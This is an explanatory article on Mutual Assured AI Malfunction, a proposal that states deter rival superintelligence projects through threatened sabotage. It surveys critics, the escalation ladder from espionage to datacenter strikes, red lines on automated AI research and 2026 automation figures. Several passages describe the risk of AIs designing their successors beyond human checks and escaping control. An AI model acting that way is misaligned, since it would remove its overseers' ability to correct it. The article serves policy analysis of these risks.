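# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM): deterring superintelligence projects by the threat of sabotage

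## What the proposal says about deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence among states competing to build advanced AI. Each state refrains from starting an AI project that threatens its rivals because it expects them to disable the project, by anything from covert tampering to a missile strike on a datacenter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM as one part of a plan for governments. The plan also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

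Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote the March 2025 paper, which predicts that states would sabotage a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, now leads the rocket company Relativity Space (Kovac, *Ex-Google CEO's Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*, 2026). Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers, when the paper came out. He has since become chief AI officer of Meta and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026).

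Deterrence means discouraging an act by shaping what the other side expects to happen if it acts. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, such as bombing an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act itself likely to fail, for example by keeping the invading army from crossing a river. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because a state racing to build superintelligence stands to lose the AI project itself.

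The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAD, each side keeps enough weapons out of reach, in submarines for example, to destroy the other even after a first strike. Neither side launches first because doing so would be suicidal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, acknowledges that the parallel is loose, since MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a rival acting before the dangerous system exists.

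### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that learns a rival is close to superintelligence is in mortal danger whether or not the rival can control the system, so it need not work out which will happen. If the rival loses control, everyone's survival is at risk, including that of the rival's allies. If the rival keeps control, it could use the system to produce new weapons faster than anyone else can answer them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this position a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals cannot resist, and compare the state that holds it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

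The rival does not have to be malicious, either. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Such a promise is easy to make, and nobody could enforce it afterwards.

The proposal also assumes that sabotage is feasible, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters that are hard to hide and defend. The argument is that states with both the motive and the means to stop a project will act, and that a government thinking of racing will expect this and hold back.

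These steps depend on different kinds of claims. The dilemma about control follows almost logically if superintelligence would be as powerful as the proposal assumes. Feasibility is an engineering and military question. The last step is psychological, since it requires governments to hold certain beliefs about each other firmly enough to act on them. Most of the dispute in this section is about the assumption behind all these steps, that whoever builds superintelligence first would dominate.

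### Intelligence recursion

The authors expect dominance because of a process they call an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from AI-assisted research, in which people use AI tools but still run the work. A laboratory whose engineers let AI write nearly all their code has not begun a recursion by this definition.

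Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Running 10,000 copies would provide the working time of a million researchers. Their working figure is only a tenfold speedup in AI development, which would fit a decade of progress into one year. They do not claim that progress would go a million times faster (a larger staff does not make an experiment on a fixed stock of chips finish sooner).

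The same speed makes loss of control likely. People cannot check a decade of design decisions in a year, least of all decisions that AIs have made about their own successors. A recursion therefore increases both risks in the dilemma, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* singles it out as the thing to deter.

### Would the leader dominate?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt it and give three reasons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. First, capabilities may keep advancing without a sudden jump, as they did from 2022 to 2025, when the United States led China by only about six months. Second, China could steal a model it cannot build. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and they think China could very likely take that file if it wanted to. Third, a state that lags in AI may still be able to protect its nuclear forces well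 enough to strike back.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of months is small only while both sides move at today's pace. As a rough illustration, suppose the leader begins a recursion six months before its rival can, and its research goes ten times faster. When the rival begins its own, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old rate, so its lead in capability has grown from six months to about five years.

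But the same arithmetic also favors the skeptics, because the rival is still only six months behind in calendar time. If its own recursion runs at the same speed, it will reach the leader's present level in six months. The lead is therefore enormous but brief, unless the recursion keeps accelerating, in which case the capability gap keeps widening for a while. Whether the lead amounts to dominance depends on what a state can do in six months with technology from five years ahead.

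The objection of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, is strongest here. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and unevenly, becoming strong in some fields long before others. Even where it brings gains, scientists must validate discoveries and factories must produce goods, which will often take years. On that view, a six-month lead would end while the new missile defenses were still being designed. The paper's defenders could reply that some weapons don't need factories. Hendrycks and Khoja list "comprehensively destructive cyberweapons" among the things a leader might develop, and software can go from design to use in days. A leader could also use its head start to cripple the rival's AI project, making a temporary lead last. The case for dominance is therefore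 much stronger for cyberattack than for conventional arms.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models in 2026 differ mostly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October, though China Daily is a state newspaper and has a reason to favor low estimates. Such percentages are hard to convert into a lead because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

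Measures in months are more useful here. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier. The gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind.

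With the tenfold speedup, a gap of four to nine months becomes a capability lead of about three to seven and a half years. Wildeford and Delaney were right about the size of the gap, and it has not grown much since they wrote, but their observation comes from a period without a recursion, so it doesn't show what would happen during one.

The measured gap may also understate the one that would matter. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, published on LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A laboratory that ran a recursion privately would release nothing for anyone to distill, though espionage, and therefore theft, would still be possible. A commenter defending the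 paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay made the odd but reasonable point that stealing a rival's weights narrows the gap between the two states, so theft is arguably itself a maiming attack (the paper's term for any act meant to slow or disable a rival's AI project).

Deterrence depends at least as much on what governments believe about dominance as on whether those beliefs are true. Mazarr accepts this, but adds that so far neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to believe in a sudden decisive moment. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

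### Description or recommendation?

The paper makes a descriptive claim and a normative claim that are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, meaning that the standoff exists whether or not anyone has chosen it. They also argue that states should maintain the standoff and make it safer by staying vulnerable to each other's sabotage and agreeing on rules for it, but say they are not advocating attacks.

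Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was making. The commenter beneath their essay conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and distinguished a descriptive claim from a normative one. The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple large AI projects, and have an incentive to do so when a rival pulls far ahead. The normative claim is that states should work to preserve that vulnerability as the technology changes, for instance by keeping their computing power in a few places when they could disperse it.

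The later essay changes the claim slightly. Hendrycks and Khoja call the starting point a "default regime of unstructured preemption" and reserve the name MAIM for what states could make of it with the right stabilizing measures. This version is more defensible because deterrence exists only if would-be racers expect sabotage and change their plans because of it. States may well have the motive and capability for sabotage today, but on Mazarr's reading of the two governments, neither is yet deterred in this way. Wildeford and Delaney likewise say that nations do not operate on the doctrine and that few people understand it.

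The normative claim can still hold if the standoff does not yet exist, because states might do well to build it. But governments would then have a choice, and the proposal would have to be judged against the alternatives on its merits.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues consider three of these alternatives. One is a hands-off strategy, which would place no restrictions on AI developers, chip sales or the release of model weights. Its supporters argue that wide access is safe because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI helps attackers more when it comes to biological weapons and critical infrastructure, where one successful attack can do vast harm and defenders are slow to fix weaknesses.

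A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development, either at once or when tests show that a model has a hazardous ability such as hacking. MAIM's proponents object that militaries want exactly these abilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. They object to the moratorium being voluntary, not to a halt itself. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a halt might hold if states could detect violations and disable the offending project, and they present MAIM as the way to achieve this.

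The proposal objects most strongly to a monopoly strategy, in which one country builds superintelligence first and uses it to secure its position. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The proposal's warning against the idea made headlines when the paper appeared, as Nolan reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The warning follows from the proposal's main argument. It argues that a giant government compound full of AI chips would be visible from space, that its purpose would be public, and that China would not wait to learn whether the project ended in American supremacy or in a loss of control.

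Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that the United States should give this option up. They argue that accepting MAIM would lock in the present balance of power and forgo a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. The United States could instead try to deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardening its datacenters, and keeping rivals uncertain about its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff in which the two sides have failed to agree on limits. The comparison depends on how well the standoff would work, so it cannot be decided from the premises about dominance alone.

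### Nonproliferation

The threat of sabotage is aimed at governments and would not deter a terrorist group, which has no datacenter to disable. For such groups, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping the means of attack out of their hands, much as states do with the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The proposal divides this task according to what needs guarding.

- **Compute security** concerns the chips. Governments should know where high-end AI chips are and stop smugglers from diverting them, through export licenses, records of resale, and features in the chips themselves that report their location or shut them down in the wrong place.
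- **Information security** concerns the weights and the research behind them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without the cost of training it, and the developer cannot take it back.
- **AI security** concerns the behavior of the model. Developers should train it to refuse help with weapons, screen what goes in and out, and open sensitive abilities (in virology, say) only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

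Even Wildeford and Delaney, who think the deterrence part needs a great deal more work, endorse the paper's aims on nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Information security, however, gives only temporary protection. If open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four months, as the figures above indicate, then guarding the weights of a closed model delays a terrorist's access to comparable abilities by about four months, unless the developers of open models also withhold the dangerous ones. Many of those developers are in China, so the policy needs Chinese cooperation. A possible basis for that cooperation is the interest Beijing and Washington share in preventing an engineered pandemic.

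### Competitiveness

A state that has renounced the race to superintelligence still has to compete with its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about chips. The United States depends on Taiwan for the most advanced ones, and a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off the supply, so they want chips made in the United States. They also want the armed forces to adopt AI widely, including in drones, and want secure supply chains for drones.

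The remaining recommendations are domestic. The proposal calls for legal rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It bases these rules on the duties that law already places on human agents: to take reasonable care not to harm the public, not to lie, and to stay loyal to the person they act for. For political stability, it recommends that governments prepare for rapid automation and use AI to improve the quality of public information.

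Making more chips at home also gives a country more of the hardware it would need for an intelligence recursion, in which AI develops better AI. The proposal distinguishes between building general strength and seeking a monopoly, but a rival counting datacenters by satellite may have trouble telling which one a country is doing.

### Chip policy in 2026

American export controls are also a form of compute security, but the controls in force in 2026 constrain Chinese AI laboratories, while the paper's nonproliferation chapter is mainly about rogue actors. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could push Chinese models up to nine months behind.

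The paper criticizes the hands-off camp partly for opposing controls on China, but those controls conflict with its own theory of deterrence. The commenter who defended the paper observed that when both sides are confident the gap will stay small, neither has much reason to sabotage the other's projects. A policy that widens the gap from four months to nine more than doubles the head start that a recursion would multiply. This makes the United States more competitive but also gives China a stronger motive for sabotage.

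### Securing weights while staying vulnerable

The advice on security contains a similar conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible partly because AI laboratories have poor security, which leaves their information "robustly accessible to well-resourced nations", and they advise states against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Yet the nonproliferation policy is for those same laboratories to secure their model weights.

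Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by aiming for a middle level of protection. The measures in their information security chapter are meant to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, not a superpower's intelligence service. This middle level is possible in principle because a major state can spend far more on a break-in than any terrorist group can.

In practice, there may be little room between security that is too weak and security that is too strong. Foreign services recruit insiders, so vetting staff and limiting who can access the model weights also makes spying harder. A laboratory that deliberately leaves room for Chinese intelligence risks letting in someone less careful the same way, such as a smaller state or a well-funded criminal gang. Companies also have a commercial reason to tighten security, since one that has spent billions on a model does not want any competitor to have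 it, whatever the effect on strategic stability.

The conflict is sharpest for theft, spying and covert tampering with a training run, because these depend on access to a laboratory's systems. It hardly arises for physical attack, because encrypting weights and screening employees does not protect a datacenter's power line or cooling plant.

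## The escalation ladder and whether sabotage can stop an AI project

For a state, spying on a rival's AI project carries very different risks from bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange such measures on an escalation ladder, where each is more severe and more visible than the one before. The five rungs are espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack (physical force, such as a missile strike) and broader hostilities.

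### The five rungs

Espionage targets information, such as where a project runs and how advanced it is. If it succeeds, the rival never notices. The risks are modest because major powers constantly spy on each other and have routine responses when they discover it, such as expelling diplomats. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little reason to monitor a rival's AI development, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. The main danger is that a government may misread what it has stolen and attack a harmless project.

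Covert sabotage targets development work, including model training and chip manufacturing. The attacker wants the results to disappoint without anyone knowing why. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so a sabotaged run can pass for an ordinary failure. This limits the diplomatic consequences, but it also weakens deterrence, because a government that blames a software bug will fix the bug and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, so the victim need not identify the attacker. That seems right, but the victim does need to suspect sabotage to be deterred.

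An overt cyberattack targets the systems that keep a datacenter running, such as its cooling or a nearby power plant. The victim can tell it has been attacked. The damage may spread, since a power plant that supplies a datacenter may also supply a hospital. Attackers also lose the method they used, because the victim will repair the weakness that let them in.

A kinetic attack openly damages or destroys the datacenter. It may kill workers, and an attack in the United States or China risks war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such attacks to be unnecessary, but they think some leaders might contemplate them if milder measures failed.

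On the last rung, a state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI. David Abecassis, who analyzes the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), notes that this crosses the line from denial to punishment. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence.)

Abecassis sees two uses for an escalation ladder. It gives the racing state several chances to back down, and it lets an attacker who is unsure whether a mild measure will work test it before trying a harsher one. But if the milder measures fail, a state determined to stop the project has to keep escalating.

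### Why the authors expect defenses to fail

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. The obvious response is to build underground, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, or six to ten years for a datacenter that would take two years on the surface. It would also push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips.

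Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier datacenters are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily. Chips also go out of date quickly, and the original paper calls replacing them in a buried supercomputer infeasible, so a state might finish its bunker and find that the hardware inside was obsolete. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the construction. Even a finished bunker would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

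Cost is a weaker argument against building a bunker than it was in early 2025. Several hundred billion dollars is now a few years' investment for Meta alone, and a superpower could certainly afford it. Construction time is a better argument, but its strength depends on when a government expects superintelligence. A bunker that takes eight years to build is no use to a government that expects superintelligence in three, though one that expects it in fifteen might start building now.

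### Keeping sabotage limited

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to stop a maiming attack from growing into a war. The first is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that a government whose datacenter loses its cooling recognizes a warning about its AI project rather than mistaking it for the start of a general attack. Another is to prefer cyberattacks to kinetic ones, which is why they want states to expand their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack and so be less likely to need missiles.

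*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large datacenters in remote places, much as the superpowers put many of their nuclear missile silos far from big cities during the Cold War. A strike on a remote datacenter would kill fewer people, which makes the threat easier to believe. The lower death toll might also tempt a government to strike on weak evidence.

The last measure is an understanding that states will not fortify their AI projects. It is modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's long-range missiles to two sites each. A later protocol cut this to one. A country that could stop the other side's missiles could attack without fearing retaliation, so both were safer if both stayed vulnerable. Similarly, a state with an invulnerable AI project could race without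 fearing sabotage.

The parallel with the ABM Treaty works better for some kinds of datacenter protection than for others. Missile interceptors and their radars are large, have one purpose, and are easy to count from a satellite. Digging a huge cavern for a datacenter or ringing one with air defenses is also hard to hide, so states could plausibly agree to do neither. But most cybersecurity is invisible from outside and serves ordinary commercial purposes, and a limit on it would be nearly impossible to define. An agreement also might not last. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defenses.

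### Delay or denial?

All these measures depend on sabotage working. Abecassis doubts that it can do more than slow a project down, and begins with attacks on training. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the end. They could then resume from the last copy saved before the damage. They would lose the work done since that copy, plus the time spent finding out what went wrong. Subtle tampering could therefore set a project back further than crude tampering, since developers might build on a damaged model for weeks before they noticed.

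Attacks on hardware have a precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as an example of covert sabotage. According to Abecassis's essay for MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis argues that AI hardware should be harder to hit comprehensively because it comes in different designs, several organizations run it, and operators who spot an attack can turn off the power. The comparison may be a little unfair, since a worm that has to stay hidden cannot break everything at once. An open attack could do more damage before anyone reacted, but it would lose the secrecy that makes covert sabotage attractive.

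Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed down but continued. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes stopped AI development. This evidence is weak because the sample is limited, as Abecassis acknowledges, and because a game's outcome depends on what its designers and referees believe about sabotage. But the games do show that informed players can keep damaging each other's projects for a long time without either side giving up the race.

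Countries add computing power quickly, which is another reason to expect an attack to delay a project rather than stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 units of AI hardware and its suppliers will deliver another 200 over the coming year. An attack that destroys 90 units leaves it with 10. A year later it has 210 units instead of 300, which puts it only about five months behind schedule. This assumes that chip factories keep working, that funding for datacenters continues after a missile strike, and that the attacker does not strike again. An attacker who wants a long delay therefore has to prevent the country from replacing the hardware.

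Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. This is probably the best argument that sabotage could be more than a nuisance. However, chips that a project has already installed keep working when the factories stop, so an attack on supply does the most harm years before a project becomes dangerous, when the evidence against the project is weakest. If a rival were weeks from an intelligence recursion, such an attack would come too late. It would also hurt many uninvolved countries that buy chips from the same few factories.

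Destroying hardware does not erase what researchers have learned. A laboratory that has found a more efficient way to train its models can still use that method on its remaining chips.

### How many targets?

Mazarr's more basic objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, a point repeated from an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues. If stopping a project requires hitting that many targets, the kinetic rung is unusable, because nuclear war is the disaster MAIM is supposed to prevent.

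One argument that sabotage could stop an AI project is that computing power is concentrated. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, considers a future in which much of a country's economic activity depends on "a few dozen high-powered digital megacampuses". It presents this as a problem for defenders, who would have to protect each campus from sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes.

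Both numbers can be right, because interrupting a project takes fewer strikes than preventing its recovery. A few dozen strikes, or fewer, might interrupt a project by wrecking the largest sites it uses. But a government could then take over the datacenters that had been serving ordinary customers and give them all to its best laboratory, which might regain a good share of its old computing power. To prevent that, the attacker would also have to hit the smaller sites, and perhaps the chip factories, and the list of targets would grow toward Mazarr's hundreds. A state that expected an attack could also disperse its hardware in advance, which is one of the measures Mazarr recommends.

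Hendrycks and Khoja reply that closing all the weak points soon would take a great deal of time and effort, which a racing state could otherwise use to improve its AI. In their view, the threat of sabotage slows that state even if nobody carries it out. They add that a state which hardens its project while refusing to talk has revealed its intentions. That inference is risky, because a state that merely feared an unjustified attack might behave in a similar way.

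So the two camps disagree less about the facts than they first appear to. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to arrangements that they can verify, but don't promise to prevent superintelligence forever. The delay has to be long enough for its purpose. To deny a rival a monopoly, a state has to set it back by more than the gap between them. For China, that gap is roughly four to nine months on the estimates given earlier, so a long enough delay looks achievable. But if the victim retaliates in kind, as players did in the tabletop exercises, both projects slow down and the gap may not change. Delay helps prevent a loss of control only if people use the time to make the systems safer or to reach an agreement.

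### Security at AI companies

The lower rungs depend on how well AI companies protect their systems. Hendrycks and Khoja think that most laboratories protect them badly. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the proposal would work, but agree that China could probably steal a model. They add that large advances in AI-enabled attack or defense could change this. Such advances need not favor the attacker, because the country most worth sabotaging is the one with the best AI, and so probably the best automated defenses. Stealing a model and sabotaging a project also require different kinds of access, and a company that cannot prevent theft may still have good backups.

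### Strikes on datacenters in 2026

Commercial datacenters have already come under kinetic attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Amazon confirmed the damage. Iran was already in conflict with the United States at the time.

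The strikes support the claim that datacenters are exposed, and they suggest that an attacker may not need anything as advanced as a hypersonic missile. They are otherwise a poor test of MAIM, because Iran was punishing a wartime enemy rather than trying to stop a particular AI project, and it hit buildings in the Gulf, not in the United States. The Modern War Institute observes that a datacenter inside a large country has some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. American companies that build frontier datacenters abroad give up part of that protection, since a rival could hit an American project without bombing American soil.

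The idea of striking Chinese datacenters reached the news in September 2026. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described a new report as a call for drills that would go as far as bombing. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, wrote the report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that published it on August 27. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

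Stokes recommends something narrower than the headline suggests. One of the report's nine recommendations is that policymakers simulate a crisis to work out when and how Washington could prevent China from building AGI. Stokes discusses strikes as an option, but an article on the French site Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which are in the middle of the ladder. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes suggests that using them to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

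The exercise would be a step toward the planning that MAIM requires, but Hendrycks and colleagues want both superpowers to hold back, whereas Stokes wants to prepare the United States in case China gets ahead. CNAS also recommends that the United States get ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which would leave both countries with the technology. Its other recommendations are to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Without such tracking, the players in the exercise would have no good way to decide when to intervene.

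## Red lines and verification

The threat of sabotage can deter a government only if it knows what would provoke the sabotage. A red line is the act or capability that triggers the threatened response, and Abecassis's essay for MIRI sets three conditions for a useful one. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor the line, and to communicate clearly where it is.

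Abecassis gives the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the United States tries to deter. This example meets the conditions fairly well. China could hardly conquer the island without a large-scale attack, satellites would pick up the fleet, and anyone can understand what an invasion is.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, as the red line for AI. This line is easy to communicate, at least in outline.

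Monitoring a recursion is harder. It would need a great deal of computing power, but so does serving millions of customers, and the two could look alike from a satellite. In a recursion, AI rather than people would decide which experiments to run, and a rival would have to learn that from inside the company. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is feasible because, they write, spying on most AI companies takes only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program.

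The hardest condition to meet is that a rival cannot avoid the line. Hendrycks and colleagues say that superintelligence would *likely* emerge through a recursion, so a state might still reach it, or get most of the way, while keeping a few people involved.

### Gradual crossing

A state can do what its rival has forbidden through a series of steps, each too small to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney, like Abecassis, call this problem salami slicing.

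Suppose a research project consists of sequential steps that take people 100 days in total. If AI does a share *f* of this work in almost no time, the project takes about 100 × (1 − *f*) days, a speedup of about 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of the work done by AI | Days left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 time |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |

At 90% automation, the table already shows the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues assume for a recursion, although people still do a tenth of the work and no recursion has begun. No row stands out as the one that should trigger an attack. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed but removes only five more days of human work, so a spy tracking how much work people still do would see little change.

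The calculation overstates the speedup because it assumes AI does its share of the work instantly, while experiments take machine time however clever the researcher is. If AI did its share ten times faster than people, research would speed up about five times at 90% automation and ten times only at full automation. The speedup would still increase gradually, but under this assumption a state that stopped just short of the red line would give up much of the benefit, which makes the line more useful.

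Whatever its effect on speed, full autonomy removes a safeguard, because people who still make a few of the decisions can notice that something is wrong and stop. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this human bottleneck essential for remaining in control, and thinks control could fail in a closed loop of self-improvement. The proposed line is therefore better suited to preventing a loss of control of AI than to preventing one state from dominating the others.

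### How automated AI research is in late 2026

American AI companies now publish figures on their own automation. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, released its figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

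The 26% measures how much of the work AI leads, which may differ from how much time it saves, so it is not the *f* in the calculation above. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. A foreign government might also hesitate to rely on a company's model to grade its own role.

OpenAI reports that it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that people still set its research priorities. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day that a human researcher does. OpenAI expects overall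 progress to rise more slowly than such measures, so a rival that read this figure as a 75% share of the work and inferred a fourfold speedup would probably be mistaken.

Performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

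The most thorough outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If AI were responsible for all of it, the formula would give an *f* between 23% and 67%. METR had extensive access to the company, so a foreign intelligence service's estimate would presumably have an even wider range.

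Even when a company sets its own line, it can be hard to tell whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Two hostile governments are unlikely to agree about an unwritten threshold if informed people disagree about a written one at a company that publishes its figures.

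### American proposals to ban self-improving AI

Some members of Congress want a legal red line on AI development. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

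In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, which has not become law. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower threshold than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules in place. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention self-improvement.

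Either bill could help with deterrence, though neither is about it. A country that bans recursion at home shows its rivals where it thinks the red line is, and a regulator with access to AI companies could supply evidence of compliance. China would still have to believe that evidence, and an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories.

Narayanan considers closed-loop self-improvement easier to regulate than superintelligence or computing power. A regulator can ask a company who approved an experiment and examine the records, but a foreign government would need an agreement to do so. A red line that works well in domestic law may therefore work badly in deterrence.

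### Whether the line comes too late

Abecassis objects that a recursion is the latest possible point at which to act. By then a state would already have AI able to do AI research, and permitted uses, such as autonomous programming, might differ little from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Some people also expect a recursion to move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond in time.

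Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. Forecasts from 2026 do not settle how long it would take. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff.

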